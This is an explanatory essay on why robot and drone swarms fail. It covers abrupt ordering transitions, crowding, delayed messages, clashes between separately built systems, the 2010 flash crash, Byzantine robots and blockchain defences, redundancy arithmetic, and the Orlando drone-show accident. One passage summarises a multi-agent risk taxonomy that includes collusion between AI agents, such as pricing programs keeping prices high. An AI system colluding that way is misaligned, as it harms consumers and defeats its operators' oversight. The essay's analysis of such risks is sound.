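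The jump appears in much smaller swarms if the errors arise in a different place. In the original rule, each particle calculates the average heading perfectly and then turns imprecisely. Grégoire and Chaté also tried a version in which each particle misjudges its neighbours' headings. In a square holding about 2,000 particles, this version jumped, while the original rule still changed smoothly. Real robots have both imprecise motors and imprecise sensors, so whether a swarm of 2,000 switches abruptly may depend on which error dominates, a detail a designer might think unimportant.

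Large groups can also fail in a way that smaller ones do not. Grégoire and Chaté added attraction between particles to hold the group together in open space, then gradually strengthened the particles' tendency to align. A group of 4,096 particles started moving smoothly and stayed in one piece. A group of 16,384 broke into several parts joined by thin filaments, and rejoined only when alignment became even stronger. Testing only the smaller group would have given no reason to expect this.

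These are idealised points rather than robots, and few people plan swarms of 16,000, so evidence from smaller simulated swarms is more relevant to engineers. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled their simulated swarm from ten drones to twenty, the alignment strength at the threshold also doubled, so a setting that lines up ten drones may leave twenty unaligned. *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a different parameter, which pushes the group towards disorder. Order broke down as this parameter rose from 10 to 15 in groups of more than ten units, and mostly somewhere between 0 and 10 in smaller groups. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), simulated robots modelled on young locusts always lined up eventually, but larger swarms took longer and lined up less completely.

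### When more robots do less

Adding robots to a fixed area also makes them get in each other's way. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002) analyses robots that look for small objects scattered around an arena. If the robots only have to pick the objects up, a larger group always does better, although each new robot adds less than the one before. If they also have to carry the objects to a "home" area, the group has an optimum size, beyond which each additional robot slows the whole group.

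*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* restates the model in detail. At any moment, each robot is searching, carrying an object home, or avoiding another robot. A set of equations tracks how many robots are in each state, based on how often robots meet objects and one another. Interference lengthens the journey home to

16 seconds × (1 + 0.08 × τ × N)

where N is the number of robots, τ is the time in seconds that it takes to avoid a collision, and 0.08 is the rate at which a robot on its way home detects another. If avoidance takes three seconds, the journey takes 35 seconds with five robots and 54 seconds with ten. Ten robots would still deliver more than five at that rate, because the number of carriers grows faster than the journey time.

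But in simulations with one to ten robots and twenty objects, avoidance took longer in larger groups, because a robot that dodged one neighbour often had to dodge another. In the model, τ therefore increases linearly with the number of robots, N. This adds a term to the journey time that grows with the square of N and eventually outpaces the number of carriers, which produces the optimum. The model's predictions agreed well with the simulations.

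No single number of robots is best in every case. A faster avoidance manoeuvre or a better-placed home area would raise the optimum. In this arena, home was at the edge and the robots crowded around it. Ken Sugawara and colleagues put home in the centre and found that doubling the number of robots halved the time, as if the robots weren't interfering with each other. Timing one robot on an empty floor would have given the same result in both arenas.

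The group size that performs best can also be risky, because it can be close to the size at which some runs start to fail. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, looked at the individual runs behind the usual averages. In one simulation, robots pushed objects towards a goal and performed best in groups of around six. In 1,000 runs at each group size, the results split into successes and failures from ten robots upwards. In another simulation, robots moved towards a light. Their speed peaked at about 15 robots, the same size at which some runs began to get stuck.

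One warehouse simulation, based on a real system in development, had more than 3,000 robots carrying goods on rails. At around 10,000 new robots per hour, the warehouse ran at full capacity in most of the 96 runs but became congested in a few. At somewhat higher rates, some runs still reached full capacity, while in others output fell to almost nothing. An average over such runs would describe neither outcome. A short test can also mislead, because a group near its critical size may work well for a long time before it suddenly jams, which the researchers call living on "borrowed time".

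Randomness can keep jams from lasting, although it destroyed order in the Vicsek model. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025) programmed simulated robots to drive towards their destinations and stop if another robot was in the way. Robots that headed straight for their destinations blocked one another and stayed stuck, but random errors in their headings let them turn away and slip past. Above a critical level of noise, large jams no longer persisted, and the group reached the most destinations just above that level. More noise than that only made the journeys longer. A typical heading error of 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees, lengthens a path by about a third.

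Liu and colleagues also derived formulas for the best number of robots and the best amount of noise, and the results were close to the optimum in simulations. The formulas assume that robots meet only in pairs, so they become inaccurate in dense crowds. Six five-minute trials per setting with small wheeled robots showed the same general behaviour. The robots' random wobbling makes it hopeless to predict their individual paths, but it also makes statistical predictions simple enough to work out with pen and paper. In AlphaGalileo's *Too Many Cooks, Or Too Many Robots?*, Liu explains that with a lot of randomness one can work with averages, which makes predictions "a lot easier".

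Robots that learn their behaviour by trial and error in a simulator, instead of following a handwritten rule, also interfere with one another, but the effect is not always abrupt. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), simulated four-legged robots went through narrow openings using only their cameras. In the scaling test, all 128 robots got through, and in larger groups fewer than 3 per cent failed. The time until three-quarters had finished rose in proportion to the number of robots, so the slowdown was predictable. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), 16 robots with laser sensors visited all 33 sectors of their arena in each of 100 tests. They interfered with one another more in dense groups, but gridlocks cleared by themselves without any communication. Neither result shows what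 would happen with real robots, which can slip, fall or touch one another.

### Acting on old information

A drone that should stay 20 metres from a mast is 30 metres away. It measures the distance once a second and corrects the whole error, so it is in the right place after one second. If a second drone following the same rule replaces the mast, both drones detect that they are 10 metres too far apart and both move 10 metres closer, which shrinks the gap to 10 metres. Both then back away by 10 metres, and the gap is 30 metres again. The gap will keep alternating between 30 and 10 metres, even though each drone would pass a test with a fixed mast.

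The designer can fix this by having each drone correct only half the error. The gap then goes from 30 metres to 20 and stays there, if the drones know each other's current position. But suppose the positions arrive by radio and are one second old. When the gap reaches 20 metres, both drones are still reacting to the report of 30, so they keep closing in. The gap in successive seconds is 30, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 20 metres, and it never settles. If the reports are two seconds old, the gap goes from 30 to 20 to 10 to zero, and the drones collide.

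A lost message has much the same effect as a late one, because a unit that receives no new report must usually keep using the last position it received. Smaller corrections reduce overshoot, and if each drone corrects only an eighth of the error, reports that are one second old no longer cause any. But the gap is then still almost 2 metres too wide after four seconds, so the swarm will also respond more slowly to obstacles.

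Real swarms have delays on this scale. In the Bordeaux flights, the controller received positions once a second but sent new commands twice a second, and a drone needed about 1.1 seconds to complete most of a commanded move. Verdoucq and colleagues think delayed and faulty transmissions, together with the wind, made their field data noisier than the simulation. Liu and colleagues instructed their wheeled robots to stop 20 centimetres apart, but communication lag made them stop closer together.

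*Decentralised, Self-Organising Drone Swarms using Coupled Oscillators* (2025) reports tests in which up to five drones visibly oscillated. The four outer drones moved back and forth relative to the centre and pushed the middle one around. The motion improved when the researchers smoothed the signals, which has a similar effect to correcting more gently. Delay may not have been the cause, since noisy measurements can produce the same movement. The drones also stayed in their starting cross shape, while five ideal units in simulation would have formed a pentagon.

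*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) logged message delays on every drone during outdoor flights and concludes that, with cheap low-power radios, delays and losses can hardly be predicted without field data. A slow component in a single drone could affect the timing of the swarm. Losses are much more predictable in simulation than in the field, where radios will not lose the same messages twice. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), which drops half of all messages in its harshest setting, repeated 1,920 earlier simulation runs and got exactly the same results.

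Designers can also leave enough room for the errors that delay causes. The six drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026) flew back and forth between random points on a circle less than six metres across, so they constantly crossed each other's paths. Each planned 1.2 seconds ahead and kept a safety radius of 45 centimetres, which the researchers chose to cover the worst error they measured in following a planned path. The drones had no collisions in about two hours of cumulative flight, despite communication delays and the loss of 0.2 per cent of messages. This shows that delay doesn't have to make a swarm unstable, but the test was short. If the drones collided once an hour on average, they would still have about a one in seven chance of flying for two hours without a collision.

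## What happens when a swarm meets other automated systems

Every swarm described so far followed rules that one team wrote and could simulate as a whole. Over a battlefield or a city, a swarm will also meet machines that somebody else built. The swarm's designers don't know those machines' rules and usually can't borrow the machines for a test. If the machines belong to an enemy, the enemy will also look for behaviour that makes the swarm fail.

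### Rules that work alone and clash together

Suppose one delivery company's drones dodge right when they meet another drone head-on, and a rival company's drones dodge left. Two drones from the same company always avoid each other, because they swerve to opposite sides. But when a northbound drone from the first company meets a southbound one from the second, both swerve east and collide. Neither company would find this fault by testing only its own drones.

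The two companies could agree on a rule of the air or test their drones together. But joint testing quickly becomes a lot of work as the number of systems grows. Ten separately built systems make 45 pairs, and a software update to one means repeating nine tests.

Enemies will not test their systems together. For example, two countries might have automated patrols facing each other across a border. Country A's system keeps 20 per cent more drones in the air than it counts on the other side, while country B's matches the number it counts. Tested against ten dummy drones, A's system launches 12 and stops, and B's launches ten and stops. Against each other, A launches 12, B matches them, and A goes up to 14, then 17, then 20, until one side runs out of drones or a commander intervenes. The same kind of feedback can arise inside a single swarm, but here no engineer has both systems' software to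 simulate them together.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures like these into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the delivery drones, which all need to avoid a crash. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the two patrols. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, for example if the pricing programs of rival companies learn to keep prices high. The paper is mostly about software agents, and the drone examples here are not cases from it.

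They also name seven causes of such failures. Agents may know different things, be connected in ways that let trouble spread, react to one another until the whole group becomes unstable, or have no way to trust one another's promises. Competition may favour agents that behave badly, a group may acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has, and attackers may exploit weaknesses that only groups have. The delivery drones collide because neither has information about the other's rule, and the patrols escalate because each adapts to the other. Collusion seems the least likely of the three failures in robots that follow fixed, handwritten rules, and the work on it concerns software. *Colosseum* (2026), for instance, covers auditing groups of cooperating software agents for collusion.

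The classification can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens. Its most useful observation for swarms is that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Hammond and colleagues add that most existing groups of agents work in tightly controlled settings, such as automated warehouses, which don't have the most severe risks. A good safety record in a warehouse with one owner is therefore weak evidence of safety on a street or a front line, where the systems have several owners.

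### An opponent that looks for the failure

Unlike wind and rain, an opponent can study a swarm and exploit its weaknesses, which can make statistical predictions much less reliable. The ten search drones from the first section covered nine-tenths of their field in time in 960 of 1,000 simulated runs. This 96 per cent success rate is a good guide only if the conditions on the day resemble a random draw from the simulated ones. An opponent who learns that most of the 40 failures happened in a strong crosswind can wait for one, and the owner should then no longer expect the drones to succeed 96 per cent of the time.

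The opponent can also use the swarm's own rules against it. These drones turn away from any other drone that comes within 20 metres. If the opponent works that out, it can fly a few fast drones at them from one side and drive them away from the part of the field where something is hidden, even though every search drone is following its program correctly.

The intruders make it harder to predict how the drones will move within the field than to predict whether they will stay inside it. The rule that turns the drones back at the edge still overrides the rule that makes them dodge, so the intruders can't push them out without also feeding them false position data.

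An opponent doesn't have the swarm's code and can't rehearse against it, and the swarm's owner can change the rules between missions. But the opponent can watch repeated flights and take apart drones that crash. It's unclear how quickly a real enemy would learn enough to steer a swarm.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure among separately built automated systems involved trading software rather than robots. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the staff's account of the main sequence of events and add an analysis of who traded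 with whom.

The collapse began in the E-mini, a contract then worth about $50,000 that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The market was already unusually volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It used an algorithm whose only instruction was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of all the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

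The first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. Other firms bought E-minis while selling shares in the companies in the index. They earned the difference in price, but their sales also spread the selling pressure from the E-mini to the stock market.

The 9 per cent rule made this worse, because trading volume rises whenever contracts change hands, even when fast traders are only reselling them to one another. Over the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 E-minis changed hands each minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in thirteen minutes, roughly five times as fast. It sped up just when other traders were least able to absorb its sales. Those sales were not the only reason for the heavy trading,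 since traders were already nervous that day. But the rule responded to high volume in the same way whether there were many willing buyers or the same contracts were being resold repeatedly.

By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning.

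Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, however, because there were too few buyers for all the sell orders. The earlier fall in their prices had automatically triggered many of these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started, and most securities had recovered.

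The pause may have caused the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the rally by giving traders the chance to provide "much needed liquidity". The company has an interest in saying so, and we can't observe what would have happened on 6 May without the pause. But the timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible because traders who had withdrawn had five seconds to return without the price moving further.

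### What the fast traders did and did not cause

High-frequency traders got much of the blame for the Flash Crash of May 2010. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and classed the sixteen most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in the price.

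The relationship between the high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly while prices were collapsing, so as far as these data show, these traders behaved as they did on any other day. The relationship did change for the slower market makers, some of whom didn't trade at all that day.

The high-frequency traders usually kept to a strict limit on how much they held. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. That was far too much for these middlemen, and most of it went to traders who could hold larger positions. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell further.

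High-frequency traders also got ahead of slower traders. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best price on offer, but they bought 58 per cent of the last 100 contracts before that price went up. They behaved similarly on the day of the crash. This helps to explain why the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* says that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The later version says that its comparison of holdings and prices does not support conclusions about cause.

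The role of the big sale is disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute at once, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders were for immediate sale at the market price. Some orders from other traders may have been fake. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, including the use of "spoofing" algorithms, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Spoofing means placing orders and planning to cancel them, so that other traders' computers react to supply or demand that isn't there. The charges don't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

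The finding about unchanged behaviour matters most for swarms. If it is right, the most active machines in the market could take part in a collapse without malfunctioning or switching to a panic mode. Their usual rules were harmless under a normal load, but this one was several times larger than they could carry. Anyone who had watched only those sixteen accounts for three days would have learned their behaviour quite accurately and still not have foreseen the crash.

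### From markets to robots

Some features of the crash apply quite directly to robots. Machines on both sides can react to one another faster than a person can follow, and they react to signs of each other's behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. The selling algorithm used only trading volume as input, and the exchange does not tell traders who is behind an order. A swarm that detects twelve approaching drones is in a similar position, because it can count them but can't read their instructions.

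Movement is much slower than trading. In the five seconds of the pause, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres, while on an ordinary day traders would exchange almost 500 E-minis. The border patrols in the earlier example can escalate only as fast as they can launch drones, which may give a commander several minutes to notice. Distance also helps, because a drone can usually affect only what is within range of its sensors, radio or weapons, whereas a falling price reaches every trader at once. This argument doesn't apply to decisions that need no movement, such as switching on a jammer or firing a missile that is already in range.

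The other big difference is that no institution can stop both sides when two hostile swarms meet, which makes robots more dangerous. The exchange could stop everyone because all E-mini trades went through its computers. Scharre calls the military version of a flash crash a "flash war". He points out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that regulators gave markets circuit breakers and that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". One side can build a pause into its own swarm, but its drones would then wait while the enemy's kept coming. The commander therefore has a strong reason to switch the pause off or set it to trigger very rarely.

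Markets can also undo some of the damage, whereas a strike on the wrong building can't be undone. The reforms CME Group wanted after the crash included clear standards for cancelling or repricing obviously mistaken trades.

The 2010 flash crash is good evidence that separately built automated systems can fail together even when many of them behave normally. It is a poor guide to how often or how fast swarms will fail this way. Nobody has published a comparable second-by-second record of two hostile robot swarms meeting.

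### False reports from inside the swarm

An opponent can infiltrate a swarm by capturing a robot and sending it back with altered software, or by breaking into one by radio. A robot can also mislead the others by accident, for example when dust covers its sensor. Researchers call a robot that behaves wrongly or inconsistently a *Byzantine* robot, whatever the reason. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors.

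A robot that stops working is much easier to cope with than a faulty one that keeps communicating. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* points out that having many spare robots protects a swarm against failures that don't influence the other robots. Spares may not protect it against a faulty robot whose messages still reach the others.

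Swarms usually agree on a number, such as the radiation level in a contaminated area, by having each robot repeatedly replace its value with an average of its own and its neighbours'. Researchers call this the linear consensus protocol. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) cites the result that if one robot always reports the same value, all the others eventually converge on it.

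Suppose that all the working robots have measured a level of 60, that one broken robot always reports zero, and that every robot hears every other. Each round of averaging then lowers the working robots' value by 10% in a swarm of ten, and by 1% in a swarm of a hundred.

| Rounds of averaging | Estimate with 1 false robot in 10 | Estimate with 1 false robot in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 54.3 |
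| 50 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

One robot in a hundred sending false values is enough to mislead a swarm measuring radiation, and adding more working robots only delays the error. The operator may not notice, because a common test for agreement checks only whether the gap between the swarm's highest and lowest values is small enough. The swarm eventually passes this test, with every robot's estimate wrongly showing almost no radiation.

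One defence, known as W-MSR, makes each robot discard the F highest and F lowest values before averaging, where F is a number the designer picks. With F set to one, the single zero in the example disappears. If two robots report zero, one zero remains and drags the estimate down as before. Strobel and colleagues report that W-MSR fails when there are more than F false robots. It also fails under a *Sybil attack*, in which one robot forges several identities and counts as several robots. The designer can't just choose a very large F, because each robot needs enough neighbours to have values left over. The filter can also discard a correct reading, because if only one robot has driven past the leak, its high value looks just like a fault.

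### Voting with a shared record

Voting has a similar weakness. In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018), the same three researchers simulated twenty small wheeled robots on a square floor two metres wide, with 400 black and white tiles. The robots had to agree on which colour was more common. The right answer was always white, which covered 66 per cent of the tiles in an easy version and 52 per cent in a hard one.

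Each robot starts with an opinion, drives around for about ten seconds on average, and measures how much of the floor beneath it has its favoured colour. It then broadcasts its opinion to robots within 50 centimetres. Afterwards, it may change its opinion using one of three rules: copy a random neighbour, go with the majority of its neighbours, or copy a random neighbour only if that neighbour has measured a higher share for its own colour. A false robot can easily exploit the third rule by claiming to have seen only black tiles, because it will then win almost every comparison.

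As a defence, the researchers had the robots record their votes on a *blockchain*, a shared record of which every robot keeps a copy. Each robot signs its entries with a digital key so that others can't vote in its name, and altering an old entry would mean redoing all the computing work done on the record since. A smart contract, a small program stored in the record, applies the voting rule and excludes robots it identifies as false. Every robot runs it and checks the result. The team varied the number of false robots among the twenty and compared how long the swarm took to decide and how often it was right. They report a "clear advantage" for the blockchain when false robots were present.

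In their 2020 simulations, Strobel and colleagues had the robots estimate the exact share of white tiles instead of voting, and compared the blockchain with plain averaging and W-MSR. They report that the swarm could now agree despite false robots, and that the method can also prevent Sybil attacks. In Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), members of the group describe a later study with real as well as simulated robots, in which the swarm neutralised harmful robots without human help. This goes beyond simulation, but all these results come from the people who developed the method.

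The shared record slows the swarm's reactions, because a robot must wait for the others to add its entry before it gets a result. The record also takes up memory, though it grew to an average of 6.8 megabytes in the 2020 simulations, which many research robots can store. Robots that are out of radio range of one another build up different versions of the record. When they meet again, they keep the version that took more computing work to produce and put the entries missing from it back in the queue. A jammer that splits a swarm in two could therefore leave each half acting on its own record for a while.

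The protection also holds only while the attacker has no more than half of the network's computing power. Exceeding that share is hard in a worldwide currency's network, but an attacker who gets into a network of twenty small robots with one powerful computer might outmatch all of them.

A signature also can't show that a report is true. A robot with a dirty sensor will still sign its wrong readings, so the smart contract has to detect suspicious reports. In the simulations, the researchers programmed both the false robots and the defence. A real opponent who knew the defence could keep its false reports just inside the range of honest ones. Such reports can't shift the group's estimate very far, but when 52 per cent of the tiles are white, a small shift may be enough to make the group choose the wrong majority colour.

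## Why many cheap units do not always make a reliable whole

A swarm can fail even when no opponent interferes, because motors jam and batteries run flat. As advocates of swarms argue, a group with units to spare can often lose some and still complete its task. But their calculation depends on units failing independently and on broken units not getting in the way of the others.

### When spare units help

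Suppose a task needs any two of three drones, and each drone has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the mission. The probability that all three last is 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. The probability that exactly two last is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3 per cent, because any of the three could be the one that fails. The group therefore succeeds in 97.2 per cent of missions, which is higher than the 90 per cent chance that a single drone lasts.

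Engineers call this a *k-out-of-N* system. A swarm has N units and needs at least k of them, and each unit works with probability r. If the failures are independent, meaning that one unit's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. Each term gives the chance that exactly i units work, and the sum gives the chance that enough of them do.

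Cheap units can make a reliable whole. For example, a search might need 85 of 100 drones, each of which fails in 5 per cent of missions. On average five drones fail, and the search can still succeed if fifteen do. The formula gives a reliability of 99.996 per cent, or about one failed mission in 27,000.

But the result depends heavily on the quality of the units:

| Chance that each unit fails | Reliability of one unit | Reliability of a group that needs 85 of 100 |
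|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 85% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 13% |

At 15 per cent, the group is much less reliable than one of its own drones. The owner can fix this by buying about 20 more drones, which would make the group as reliable as it was at 5 per cent. This may still save money if the worse drones are much cheaper.

The designer also has to know k, the minimum number of working robots the task needs. If one survivor could finish the job, the swarm would fail only when every unit failed, which for ten drones with a 5 per cent failure rate would happen about once in ten trillion missions. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, reject the assumption that one survivor is enough for swarms whose behaviour comes from interaction, because one robot alone can't produce that behaviour. They add that the minimum number is often hard to determine.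 Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, distinguish "parallel work", which any one robot could finish given time, from "team work", which needs several robots at once.

One failure can also make others more likely. When one engine of a four-engined aircraft stops, the other three work harder and wear out sooner. According to Winfield and Nembrini, the same may happen in a swarm that carries or sorts objects, but much less in one that only has to move together.

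### One fault in every unit

A *common-cause failure* is one fault or event that disables or misdirects many units at once. Suppose that in 1 per cent of missions, an error in the software that all 100 search drones share disables every one of them. The chance of success is now

0.99 × 99.996% = 98.996%

The search fails in just over 1 per cent of missions, and the shared error causes more than 99 per cent of those failures. Doubling the number of drones would make almost no difference. Even if the error occurred only once in 10,000 missions, it would still cause nearly three-quarters of the failures.

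A shared event can make the group much less reliable without disabling every unit. If strong wind on one day in ten doubles the drones' failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent, their average failure rate rises only to 5.5 per cent. But the group now fails in about 0.4 per cent of missions, more than a hundred times as often as before. Someone who put only the average failure rate into the formula would miss nearly all of this risk.

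Identical units can fail together because they have the same program and parts, and they may all rely on the same satellite signals or act on the same false report. Winfield and Nembrini list the absence of any "common-mode failure point" among the strengths of swarms, and they are right that a leaderless swarm has no central controller whose loss stops every unit. But their analysis covers only random faults in individual robots, and they write that design errors are much harder to analyse for a swarm as a whole. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected a small design weakness in their own robots, whose battery connector might have made them all less reliable than other models.

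The owner could mix units with different software so that one programming error would not affect them all. But units from different makers may then clash, like the delivery drones that dodge in opposite directions.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, an error shared by hundreds of drones injured a child at a holiday show in Orlando, Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* calls the drones a swarm, but they were not one by the definition used here, because each drone followed a flight path from a file instead of adjusting to its neighbours.

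The company Sky Elements laid out 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. About five did not accept the launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet, then removed two drones that still weren't ready. The drones did not rise in even layers at take-off. When they moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell.

The board published its final report in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account, the centre of the show was about 5 metres from its intended position in the software, which therefore assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the show ended up about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The investigators identified the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre over the launch site. They also found that the company had no formal process for a second, independent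 check of such settings.

One drone, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the drone's last recorded speed as about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour).

The show also had a *geofence*, a virtual boundary meant to keep stray drones away from people. The fence depended on the same heading as the flight paths, so the wrong heading rotated it along with the show and brought it too close to the audience. The pilot's laptop still had an old fence setting that the company had replaced twelve days earlier, which reduced the safety area further.

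This could have happened even if all 500 drones had passed individual tests. A true swarm, with a rule for dodging neighbours, might have avoided some of the collisions, but the same wrong settings would still have placed the whole group too near the audience.

### Finishing the job and doing no harm

The pilot lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35. About nine in ten of the drones that took off finished the performance. He let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The show would count as a success by the standard of the earlier search, which needed 85 of its 100 drones.

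Reliability in this sense means only that the group completes its task. Spare units can take over from a drone that stops searching, but they can't undo the harm if one hits a child, so the group avoids harm only if every unit does.

If each of 1,000 units has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a harmful error during a mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

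If each unit independently makes a harmful error once in 1,000 missions, the chance that at least one unit does so during a mission is about 1 per cent with ten units and about 10 per cent with a hundred. To keep that chance at 1 per cent with 1,000 units, each unit could make a harmful error only about once in 100,000 missions, so it would have to be a hundred times safer. Safer units are likely to cost more, which is a problem for anyone who wants many units because they are cheap.

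A single machine with the same error rate would also have a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 missions. Its owner could ground it after the first error and look for the cause, but the swarm's errors all happen within one mission.

Shared errors concentrate harm in a few missions. If the same software fault makes all 1,000 units go wrong together in 0.1 per cent of missions, the average is still one error per mission, as it was with independent errors, but each affected mission contains a thousand harmful errors and the other 99.9 per cent of missions are harmless. A test of a hundred missions would probably reveal independent errors dozens of times, but would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the shared error entirely. Scharre's 2016 warning of "mass fratricide" was about shared errors of this kind.

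### The robot that was only half broken

Failed units can also hold back the working ones. Bjerknes and Winfield studied this by causing faults in a group of ten e-pucks (small wheeled laboratory robots) as the group moved towards an infrared beacon.

Each robot steered away from any neighbour that came too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to dodge, it turned towards the rest of the group, which it sensed by the other robots' flashing infrared lights. Its beacon sensor detected only whether the beacon was visible, not its direction. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others. This difference made the whole group move towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres per minute. No robot could have found its way there alone, and in the experiments the method needed at least five.

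Bjerknes and Winfield first treated the group as a 5-out-of-10 system. They took the average time before a robot fails to be eight hours, from a study that had tracked 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. If that average is T, a robot is still working after time t with probability e^(−t/T). The formula then gives the following values:

| Time | One robot still works | At least 5 of 10 still work |
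|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 81% | 99.5% |
| 200 minutes | 66% | 92% |
| 300 minutes | 54% | 71% |
| 480 minutes | 37% | 29% |

The group does much better than one robot at first, then loses its advantage as failures use up the spares. But this calculation assumes that failed robots simply disappear.

In the experiments, the effect of a fault depended heavily on its type. A robot with failed infrared sensors slowed the group down, but the whole group still reached the beacon. For robots that stopped moving, the researchers measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. The baseline in the table is the time the group would need to pass a failed robot if the failure did not slow the group.

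| Fault, ten runs each | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One completely dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two completely dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, and the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A completely dead robot emits no signal, so the others drive around it as they would any obstacle. The 59 seconds it seems to add could easily be chance, since individual runs varied by more than that. A robot whose motors have failed still flashes its lights, so its neighbours detect it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it. This holds the group in place unless the pull towards the beacon is stronger. In one run, a working robot stayed behind and kept circling the broken one.

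Winfield and Nembrini had already predicted this for a swarm with a different rule, in which robots turn back when they start to lose radio contact with the group. They reasoned through how each of six possible faults would affect five collective behaviours, without deliberately breaking any robots. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had minor effects. The other six were serious, and in all of them a robot stopped moving but stayed in contact with the group. Total failure, the worst fault for a single robot, was the least harmful to the swarm.

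They also tried a simple formula for the swarm's reliability:

R = (1 − m)ᴺ − dᴺ

Here m is the chance that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it keeps working, and d is the chance that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the cases in which all the robots fail completely. With m at 0.1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, the best size for a swarm is three or four robots. Each extra robot makes it less likely that all of them will fail completely, but it is also another potential anchor. Winfield and Nembrini are right to attach a "health warning" to this result, because the formula assumes that a single anchor always stops the swarm, and in the later trials ten robots always got away from one.

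### Why a larger group did worse on paper

Bjerknes and Winfield built a better model from their measurements. As this type of swarm grows, its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of robots, and its width increases in proportion to √N. The time it needs to leave a failed robot behind is therefore proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot, so 40 robots would need almost an hour.

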